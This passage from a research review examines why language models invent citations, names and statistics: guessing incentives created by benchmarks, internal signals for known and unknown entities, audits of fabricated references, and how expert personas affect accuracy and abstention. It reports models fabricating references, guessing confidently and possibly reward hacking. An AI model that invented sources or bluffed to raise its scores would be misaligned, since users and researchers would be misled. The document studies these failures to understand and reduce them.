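which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose the cardiologist's 23% has a 40% chance of being right. With no penalty, giving the figure earns 0.4 points on average. If t is 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and the figure loses 0.2 on average. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points and it loses 1.4, so "I don't know" is clearly the better reply.

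Stating the penalty does not solve the problem by itself. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. They apparently answered many questions on which their chance of being right was below the threshold. According to the paper, users also rarely specify how confident they want an answer to be.

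The incentive to guess works indirectly, through developers. They use leaderboard scores to choose training data, methods and models for release, so they may select for guessing without meaning to.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this account, arguing that a model "does not choose between answering and not answering" because it only computes the next token. On this view, incentives could change the style of the output but not the need to generate something. The paper describes the mechanism correctly, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because "I don't know" is also a string of tokens and training can make it more likely. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions and o4-mini declined 3%, which is more than a difference in style. OpenAI's post about its 2025 paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models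 can abstain.

Another objection comes from the theory of computation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with a computable standard of truth on every possible input. But Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that one could easily build a model that never hallucinates, by having it answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and otherwise say "I don't know". The two claims seem compatible, because the proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, while Kalai and colleagues accept abstention as valid. The second definition is more useful to the cardiologist's user, who would much rather hear "I don't know" than the name of a nonexistent trial.

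In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether rewards cause models to invent citations, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. He used models with published weights from successive stages of training and registered his predictions in advance. Some results fit the incentive account. On questions about real but obscure works, the share of all responses, including those that cited nothing, with an invented citation rose from about 5% before post-training to 57% after it. Across all the questions, asking post-trained models for citations raised the share from 34% to 74%. Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer on the surface features of citations, without information about which ones were real. It scored the post-trained models' responses higher 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations.

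Other results fit the reward-hacking explanation less well. Naboulsi predicted that invention would rise most steeply on the obscure works, where bluffing would help a model most, but it did not. Most of the rise had also occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate sample dialogues, before any training on which answers people prefer. He concludes that reward hacking is possible "but not proven", and that the models may simply be following instructions.

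The timing seems to support imitation as the explanation. If the sample dialogues show an assistant who supplies sources on request, the network learns to imitate that assistant even when it has no sources to supply. Incentives could still play a part, because developers may choose sample dialogues that look well sourced. The low starting figure is also partly misleading, since the models rarely cited anything before post-training.

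### Signals for known and unknown names

To abstain when it doesn't know something, a model needs an internal signal that distinguishes what it has learned from what it has not. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the result in Llama 3.1 8B. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model correctly supplied at least two facts about it and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

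The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler components. One component was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. The first responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the second to "Turquoise Submarine", which doesn't exist.

When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. The signal appears to work partly by disrupting the step that retrieves facts associated with a name. When they strengthened the "known" signal, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss.

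Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly overall, whereas removing the "unknown" signal from the weights reduced them greatly. Both effects were weaker in the other two models. Ferrando and colleagues found the signals with a tool trained on the base model, so post-training probably connected an existing signal to the assistant's refusals.

In 2025 Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "can't answer" signal is active by default when the Assistant is about to reply, and signals for familiar names suppress it. This lets the model answer when someone asks which sport Michael Jordan played, but the suppression can also happen when the model does not know the answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, his name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" signal, and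 the model named the wrong paper.

The cardiologist's invented trial could arise the same way. The model probably recognises the drug's name, which may suppress the "can't answer" signal even if the weights hold nothing about the trial. But Anthropic's evidence for the misfire comes from a single case, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows.

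Naboulsi found a signal tied more closely to the citation itself. He trained a probe on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, as it processed real and invented citations. On new questions, the probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.886. A probe trained on general true and false statements scored 0.434 on the same task, no better than chance. Naboulsi cautions that this does not show that the network represents a citation as fake.

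If networks carry such signals, it is puzzling that they still answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, using ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first token of a reply, they compared the scores of two tokens: the most likely one to begin an answer and the most likely one to begin an abstention. The difference between the scores correctly predicted in 97.6% of cases whether the model would answer. It also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another.

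They traced the difference in logits between the answering and abstaining tokens to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the network. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly to prevent an answer. For one unanswerable question, the final difference was 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as likely as the abstaining one at a temperature of 1. An expert persona could plausibly strengthen the early push towards answering.

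This order differs from Anthropic's account, in which models abstain by default and familiarity overrides that default. The difference may come from the models or from the questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer and passages that lacked the needed information, not facts that a network had failed to learn, so their results are only indirect evidence about invented citations.

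Strengthening the signal for abstention by amplifying the later components a thousandfold barely changed how many unanswerable questions the models answered. A small separate classifier that used the activity of the same components was right about when to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models were.

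## How often models invent references, names and figures

Invented references are easier to count than other invented details, because anyone can look up whether a paper exists. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it. The models came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could not search the web. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that does not appear to exist. For the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

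The prompts asked for a title, authors, journal, year and an identifier, which is a number that leads to the paper's record. The researchers searched for every title in four large indexes and sorted the responses into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title matches a real paper and an identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title matches a real paper but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
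| Fabricated | The title matches no paper in the indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model gave no reference | 1.7% |

"Fabricated" here covers any title without a match, whatever the cause. Some of these titles could be errors the models learned, since false references already circulate in print. The researchers could test this because 50 of the 69 removed references were fabrications they had found in published papers. A model that had learned one of them should have repeated it, but this almost never happened. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' titles had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the printed fabrications, and the identifiers overlapped in 0.1% of cases. Most of the fabricated references were therefore probably new inventions, although a few may be real papers whose titles the model garbled.

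The rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, had the highest rate and produced no verifiable references. Where the study included several sizes of model from one developer, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. The 55.4% figure therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers included, and it covers none released after May 2026.

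### Real papers with invented authors

Many of the verifiable references still contained mistakes. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. The model typically gave the correct first author and made up the others. This may be because other papers cite a work as "Andersen et al.", so the training text repeats the first author's name far more often than the other names.

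Models that are equally good at naming real papers can differ greatly in how often they name the authors correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gave verifiable references about 77% of the time, but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in 28.7%.

The fabrication rate depends heavily on whether a citation with one invented coauthor counts as fabricated. Topaz and colleagues count only invented titles, which gives 55.4%. Adding verifiable references with a wrong author, journal or year raises the total to 71.4%, and adding partial matches raises it to 83.4%. One partial match combined the exact title of a heart study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field, and the best model, Opus 4.6, reached 54.6%. The researchers did not check whether the references supported the passage, so even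 a correct one might not.

### How refusals change the rate

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2% of all responses. It also declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time, usually a sensible thing to do when a model cannot supply a reliable one. In every 1,000 responses, then, it declined 521 times and answered 479 times, and 102 of the answers named a nonexistent paper:

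- fabrications as a share of all responses: 102 ÷ 1,000 = 10.2%
- fabrications as a share of answers: 102 ÷ 479 = 21.3%

In general,

rate among answers = rate among all responses ÷ (1 − share declined).

For someone who already has a citation from the model, the relevant figure is the fabrication rate excluding refusals. Opus 4.8 no longer ranks first on that measure. Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% of all its responses and declined fewer than 3%, so at most 13.4% of its answers were fabrications.

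Ideally, a model would decline exactly those requests for which it would otherwise invent a reference. Opus 4.8 seems to have fallen far short of this. The earlier Opus 4.6 rarely declined and gave a verifiable reference in 77.6% of its responses, so it fabricated at most 22.4%. If Opus 4.8 had mostly declined the passages that lead to inventions, the fabrication rate among its remaining answers should have been well below 22.4%, but it was 21.3%. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways and the researchers did not run every model on the same number of passages.

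### Asking for a list of papers

Filling in a missing citation is hard because the model has to find a paper that fits one particular sentence. Users often ask instead for several good papers on a topic, which lets the model choose famous ones.

Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three chat programs for ten recent papers on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain conditions. They used the ordinary web versions with search turned off, and their prompt told the programs not to invent anything. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which program had produced them. Of these references, 28.3% were to papers that did not exist, and another 26.7% contained errors. The share of nonexistent papers was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

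Results also varied sharply by topic, so testing a model on only one topic can make it seem more reliable than it is. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on dangerously raised pressure in the skull, but nine out of ten on each of two other topics.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected far more citations, 69,557 in all, from ten mostly small or mid-sized models. He used three kinds of prompt on about a hundred topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI:

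- **Free recall.** The system prompt described a research assistant and told it to cite only papers it was confident exist, but also to list at least eight. Some of these prompts asked for the most influential papers and others for recent advances.
- **A supplied list.** The model had to choose five papers from a list in the prompt.
- **No citations.** The model had to explain the topic in its own words.

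Naser reports rates of invented citations from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and his totals give 41.7% overall. These figures are probably too high. He scored each citation from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the closest record in three databases, and treated anything below 80 as invented. With a cut-off of 65, the overall rate falls to 17.4%. His own check supports the lower cut-off, because a model with web search looked up 75 of the citations that scored between 65 and 79 and judged 71 of them to be real. More than half of the citations counted as invented in the 41.7% figure therefore seem to be real papers with some details wrong.

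Some of Naser's comparisons hold at either cut-off. GPT-5-mini invented fewer citations than the older GPT-4o-mini, but Haiku 4.5 invented more than Haiku 3.5, so a newer model is not always better. All ten models also invented citations more often when asked for recent papers than for influential ones, with overall rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. Naser does not explain why both figures exceed his overall rate, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

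The difference makes sense if models invent more on subjects that their training text covers less. Naser also describes an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

The third kind of prompt explicitly told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause models to invent them, but this result shows only that the models followed the instruction. Naboulsi's post-trained models often invented citations even when he had not asked for any.

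### Judging a citation by its appearance

Naser also tested whether a program could spot invented citations without looking them up. He trained a classifier on 27 features of the citation's text, such as the length of the title, the number of authors and the year. It separated the invented citations from the real ones with an AUROC of 0.876. When he tested it on models whose citations were not in the training data, the AUROC averaged 0.834 and ranged from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

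Authors were among the best clues. Real citations contained "et al." 22% of the time and invented ones only 5%, and the invented ones listed slightly fewer authors. But the classifier learned from labels based on the strict cut-off of 80, so many of its "invented" examples were probably real papers with misstated details. It may have learned to recognise careless citations as much as fictional ones. It also has no access to the network's internal activity, and a prompt that merely told the model to write "et al." might fool it. (Naser's other checks, which look for citations that recur when someone repeats the prompt or asks another model, do not have this weakness.)

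### When the model can search the web

With web search, a program can copy a reference from a page instead of producing it from the weights. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined how often such programs still cite web addresses that never existed. They tried to open each address and searched for the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a dead address as invented if the archive had no copy of it, although the archive is incomplete and some of these pages may have existed.

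Across ten systems, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the cited web addresses were apparently invented. None of the broken links from four of OpenAI's search models had an archived copy, so all of those links were apparently invented. Rao and colleagues think these models may sometimes write an address without taking it from the search results.

The study also covered two deep research agents, programs that run many searches and then write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a smaller share than most of the ordinary search models did, so the combined figure does not show that deep research agents are generally worse.

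Checking web addresses helps a lot. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether an address works and let them correct their answers. They report that fewer than 1% of the addresses remained broken, but their detailed results list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as likely inventions. The tool could not classify 10–20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds.

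All of the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the study tested only web addresses. Even if the cardiologist had cited a working page about the right trial, the page might give 18% where he gave 23%. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every chat tool it tested except OpenEvidence, a specialised medical service, returned some invented citations.

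### Invented references in print

The group that tested the 26 models had already checked 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references, in an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, the group found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, including one paper with 18 fakes among its 30 references. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

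Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The researchers could not establish the cause. Practical Neurology notes that they also considered deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers.

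The true number may be much higher. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references in four archives to real titles. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase over the rate before chatbots became common. They estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. For PubMed Central, which the *Lancet* audit also used, they estimate 8,140 in August 2025 alone, about twice what the audit found in more than three years.

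The audit confirmed that individual references were fabricated, but it excluded any without a PubMed identifier. That would miss many inventions, since more than half of the nonexistent papers in Seifi and Seyfi's test had no identifier at all. The audit also did not estimate how many fabrications it had missed. Zhao and colleagues cannot say which individual references are fake, and their total for 2025 assumes that the trend up to August continued. But the rise was steepest in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of language models, which supports their explanation.

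They also found that most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones. Real researchers named in invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. One would expect this if a network fills in the author with names that its training text often links to the subject.

Experts in AI miss these references too. GPTZero, a company that sells a reference checker, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. At least three reviewers had read each paper. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* lists 100 invented citations that the company's staff had confirmed. They came from about 1% of the papers, and 13 were in a single paper. A few were obviously fake, with authors such as "Firstname Lastname", but one had the correct first author and four invented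 coauthors, the same pattern that Topaz and colleagues found.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, judged 66 of the 100 citations to be complete inventions and 27 to be mixtures of real and false details. He suggests that a model learned one of the inventions from an earlier preprint with the same false citation, rather than making it up. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA and have similar titles, so the preprint may just be an earlier version whose reference list the authors reused.

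When a reader can look up a citation, its authors are worth checking first. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the 100 citations through a program that compares each one with the closest real paper. The program did not verify 94 of them, mainly because the authors did not match. The titles were often close to real ones, so searching for the title alone could have misled a reader. The test included no genuine citations, so it doesn't show how often the program would wrongly flag a real one.

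Invented references are still rare in the literature. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found only 30 in computing education research, in 14 papers, although the number at the field's SIGCSE conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### Names and figures outside reference lists

There is little data on how often models invent statistics and personal names in ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues point out that a researcher has to extract each claim, find evidence about it and judge whether it is true, without the kind of index that exists for papers. The 23% in the cardiologist's reply would take much longer to check than the title of the trial.

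Tests with short factual questions come closest to measuring how often models invent specifics, since many of the answers are names, dates or numbers. In the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues, 78.9% of the answers o4-mini gave were wrong, compared with 56.5% of GPT-5-mini's. The gap is much larger when the total includes questions the models declined to answer. These rates cover all wrong answers, an unknown share of which will be stored errors or failed recall rather than inventions.

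Beyond that, the evidence is mostly individual cases. In June 2026 Techdirt carried an article by Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, about a website called News-USA Today. Within two months the site had quoted five EFF experts who do not exist, including "Sarah Chen" and "Javier Morales". Richman blames AI-written news, but he could not see how the site produced the articles.

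## How an expert persona changes accuracy and fabrication

An expert persona could change how well a model recalls what it encodes, how readily it answers when it encodes nothing relevant, or only how authoritative it sounds.

Most studies of expert personas have measured accuracy, and they disagree about whether the persona raises or lowers it. No published experiment seems to have varied an expert persona and counted the specifics the model invented, so the evidence on fabrication is indirect.

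### What a prompt can change

For a given network and set of questions,

fabrication rate = u × a × i,

where u is the share of questions whose answers the network does not encode, a is the share of those questions that it answers anyway, and i is the share of those answers that contain an invented specific. The rate is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. The last factor is usually below 1 because some answers are lucky guesses, some repeat stored errors and some are too vague to contain a specific.

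A system prompt leaves the weights alone, so u is the same for the cardiologist as for a plain assistant. The persona can still affect a, which matters a great deal. (Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of 26 models largely because it declined half the requests.) It can also affect i, by changing how much detail the answers contain. If an answer has k specifics, and each has an independent chance f of being an invention, then

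i = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If f is 0.3, an answer with one specific detail has a 30% chance of containing an invented one, and an answer with three has a 66% chance. A persona that adds detail will therefore raise the fabrication rate even if each detail is as reliable as before.

A prompt can also help or hinder recall of facts that the network does encode. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about heart drugs, and the network encodes the answers to 60 of them. In this invented example, the expert persona slightly improves recall and makes the model more willing to answer:

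| Result | No persona | Expert persona |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, right | 48 | 51 |
| Encoded, wrong (failed recall) | 6 | 6 |
| Encoded, declined | 6 | 3 |
| Not encoded, right by luck | 2 | 3 |
| Not encoded, invented | 18 | 27 |
| Not encoded, declined | 20 | 10 |

The persona raises the fabrication rate from 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18% to 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 27%. It also raises the number of right answers from 50 to 54, so the expert would score higher on a test that counts only right answers. If the test also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the plain assistant would score 26 and the expert 21.

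An expert persona could also reduce fabrication. Real cardiologists sometimes say they would need to look something up, and a model that has learned this habit might decline to answer more often when it plays one.

### Three studies of accuracy

AI companies often recommend expert personas, such as "You are a world-class Python developer" in OpenAI's developer materials. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested such prompts on six models from OpenAI and Google. The multiple-choice tests were GPQA Diamond, with 198 doctoral-level science questions, and a set of 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. The expert prompts described a world-class expert in one of eight subjects. Other prompts described a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

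On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model, even when the expert's subject matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert, and accuracy fell significantly in nine cases. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with five of the expert personas, including a gain of 8.9 percentage points with the engineering expert.

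That gain is hard to interpret, because a young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 9.8 points. The prompt described a child who "sometimes mixes things up", so expertise is very unlikely to explain the improvement. Basil and colleagues attribute both results to quirks of the particular models. The study's usual system prompt also called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the comparison may understate the effect of an expert persona on a model without that description.

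Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, reached a more negative conclusion about accuracy. They tested six open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on MMLU, an older and easier test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The personas had three lengths, from a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", to a description of about 150 tokens. In the main comparison, apparently for Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the label and 66.3% with the long description.

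Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found that expert personas had mostly neutral or positive effects. They tested nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using single-sentence personas such as "You are an expert in biology". Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with no significant losses from experts tailored to each question. Very narrow experts hurt Gemma 2 27B on 22% of the tasks and helped it on 11%.

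Some of the gains may come from the information in the persona rather than its authority. Another model wrote each tailored persona after reading the question, so calling the answering model an expert in "somnambulism" also gives it the topic of a question about sleepwalkers. One of the examples given to the model writing the personas described an expert who applies information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". This is effectively an instruction for the task, which required models to follow a passage over what they had learned. Expert personas never hurt any model's performance on that task.

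Irrelevant details lowered accuracy more than expertise did. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names or six favourite colours, and accuracy on some tasks dropped by almost 30 points. That figure comes from the worst name or colour for each task, and the worst of twelve results will tend to be low even if names make no difference on average. But a separate analysis of all the results found that irrelevant details significantly reduced accuracy. An expert persona with a name and a life story may therefore reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to expertise.

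### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Basil and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Luz de Araujo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six commercial models | Six open models, mostly 7–8 billion parameters | Nine open models, 2–72 billion parameters |
| Persona | Short description | About 5, 75 or 150 tokens | One sentence |
| Scoring | 25 answers per question | Probabilities of the letters A to D | One answer per question, at a temperature of 0 |
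| Effect of experts on accuracy | Usually none, some losses | Losses | Usually none, some gains |

Hu and colleagues and Luz de Araujo and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so model size alone does not explain the disagreement. Persona length explains only part of it. In Hu and colleagues' main comparison, scores fell 3.6 points with the five-token label and 5.3 points with the long description.

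Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the network into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts from pretraining. Two of their findings fit this. Longer personas did more harm. Also, among the three models with ordinary chat training, Llama 3.1 8B, which they consider the most attuned to system prompts, lost the most accuracy. It fell from 68.4% to 46.3%, while Mistral 7B, which has no default system prompt, fell from 59.8% to 58.4%.

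Other results in the same paper fit less well with the idea that instructions interfere with recall. If they do, removing the default system prompt should help or make no difference, but it reduced Llama's accuracy by 4.4 points. The content of the persona also matters, since a suitable expert did less harm than an arbitrary character. Qwen scored 69.0% with the persona chosen for each subject but averaged 66.9% across all twelve personas, which included a storyteller and a safety monitor.

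Hu and colleagues also didn't use an expert persona for every subject. MMLU has four subject groups, and for two of them, the social sciences and a mixed group called "other", they had no specialist and used a "helpful assistant" persona instead. Their text describes losses in all four groups, but their detailed results for Qwen show losses only in the two groups with the helpful assistant, and no change in science or the humanities, which had specialists. Llama, however, lost about 14 points in each of the two groups with specialists.

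Llama's result in the social sciences is the strangest. With the helpful assistant persona, its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With the same persona, it still scored 68.0% on the "other" questions. A general weakening of recall should not affect one group of questions so much more than another, or push a score below chance.

The scoring method may explain the widespread losses. Hu and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and taking the highest, instead of letting the models write out their answers. If a persona makes a model likely to start with words such as "The correct answer", all four letters become improbable, and the most probable of them may reflect only a bias toward that letter. The model could then fail a question that it would have answered correctly in a sentence. The other two studies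 scored what the models wrote, and neither found losses as widespread.

Personas can also cause errors in written answers. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly gave 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it counted only nine outcomes that gave a total below 3, when there is just one. (*HACK* (2025) uses ten persona prompts to look for known answers that a model loses when the prompt changes.)

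An expert persona seems unlikely to make a model much more accurate. It can make a small model less accurate, but Hu and colleagues' figures probably exaggerate the harm to written answers. All three studies used models released before 2026.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

A model can't invent a citation on a multiple-choice test, because the wrong answers are already written. When it doesn't know the right one, it normally guesses. If the 100 questions about heart drugs each had four options, the model would guess at all 40 questions it didn't know, with or without the persona, and get about ten right. The nine extra inventions would not appear in the results.

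Basil and colleagues nevertheless found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was clearly less willing to answer when its persona was an expert in the wrong field. It declined an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts at each question, usually saying it lacked the relevant expertise. An economist persona, for example, could stop the model from attempting physics questions it would otherwise have answered.

This suggests that whether the network answers sometimes depends on the character's expertise rather than on what the network has learned. That could be dangerous when the expertise matches the question. If the character is a cardiologist and the question is about a heart drug trial, the character's expertise gives the network no reason to decline, even if the network never learned about the trial. But the study reports frequent refusals for only one model, and it does not show that a matching expert answers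 more questions than a plain assistant.

### What happens in written answers

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the cardiologist's. They gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, law, finance and other fields, including one from a user with three days of chest pain. The model answered each question with no role, with a general expert role such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and with more detailed roles selected by a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

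The general expert role barely changed the average accuracy rating, which was 4.052 with the role and 4.054 without it. The depth-of-expertise rating rose from 3.638 to 3.823, while clarity fell from 4.896 to 4.716. More detailed roles further raised depth and reduced clarity, with slightly lower accuracy ratings.

These ratings provide little evidence about fabrication. A model assigned them by judging the text, without counting false citations or figures, so a plausible but nonexistent trial could have passed as accurate. The style of the answers is also mixed evidence. Answers with the detailed roles were longer and used more specialist terms, which gives a model more chances to invent something, but they often contained more caveats as well.

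Some citation studies give the model a professional role but do not vary it. *GhostCite* (2026) tells the model that it is "a senior academic research assistant" and must provide an exact number of references without apologies or explanations. This leaves the model almost no way to abstain, so any references it invents could result from the role, the demand for references or both.

Naboulsi varied the prompt while keeping the weights fixed, although he did not use personas. He found that asking for citations greatly increased the share of responses with invented ones. Because longer answers could explain this increase, he also included a prompt that asked for a thorough answer of similar length but did not mention sources. Post-trained models invented a citation in about 45% of responses to this prompt, compared with 74% when he asked for citations, so the request had an effect beyond length.

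Part of that effect came from the number of citations. Across all his models, including those without post-training, the request barely changed the share of responses that cited something (67.7% to 66.6%), but it raised the average number of citations per response from 0.87 to 1.48. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the difference in how post-trained and base models responded to the request shrank but did not disappear. An expert persona could work the same way if the character cites more studies to support its advice, even when no one asks for them.

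Telling the models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing had the opposite effect, and only 31.9% of responses cited anything. Such a large change from one added instruction suggests that the models often supply citations because the prompt seems to call for them. They may also treat an expert persona as a less direct request for citations.

### How prompts change willingness to answer

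*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studied abstention more broadly, testing 20 models on 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others have false premises or answers nobody knows.

The researchers added a system prompt that described when the model should abstain. Models then abstained more often when they should have, with few additional unnecessary abstentions. This is good evidence that a system prompt can change whether a model answers, though this prompt gave explicit instructions and did not assign a profession. The researchers doubt that the prompt made the models any better at reasoning about uncertainty.

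They also found that training for step-by-step reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by an average of 24% in two models, compared with similar models without that training. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question, then gave a definite final answer. If a model with an expert persona does the same, users will see a confident answer without the doubt that preceded it.

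*AbstentionBench*, like the questions Nguyen and colleagues used, mostly tests whether a model notices a problem with the question, so it is only indirect evidence about how models handle facts they never learned. A model could get better at noticing that a question lacks information and still invent citations as often as before.

A character's own earlier confidence may also make a model less likely to abstain. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models a conversation in which the assistant had already stated an answer confidently. When neutral evidence followed, the confident answer reduced abstention by 31.9 points in Gemma and 6.7 points in gpt-oss, compared with a conversation without that answer. Nemotron almost never abstained in any condition.

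This suggests that a model playing a confident character may be less likely to back down. But the earlier turn supplied an answer as well as a confident tone, and the models may simply have repeated that answer. User pressure did not have the same effect. When a user insisted on a claim and asked for confirmation, abstention rose by 41.3 points in gpt-oss. According to the paper, a reply such as "I can't confirm that" counted as abstention, so the rise may partly reflect how the user phrased the request.

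### Changing the character directly

Researchers can also change a model's character without a prompt. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. Researchers find the pattern for a trait by comparing the activity in responses that show it with the activity in responses that don't. When they strengthened the "hallucination" pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B as the models wrote, the models began to invent information.

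The models invented more because something resembling a character trait had changed how they responded. They had not lost facts, since their weights stayed the same. The researchers also tried system prompts that discouraged or encouraged inventing things, and found that when a model was about to make something up, the pattern became active before the response began. A prompt can therefore put the network into this state before it starts to answer.

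Those prompts targeted the trait itself, but "You are a senior cardiologist" does not tell the model to make things up. The cardiologist prompt may have no effect on the pattern, or may weaken it if the network associates doctors with being careful. A simple test would be to measure the pattern just before the response, with and without the prompt, on questions about trials that do not exist.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, changed the models' character through training. They rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer and more empathetic style, aiming to preserve their content, and trained five models on the results. They then asked the models questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

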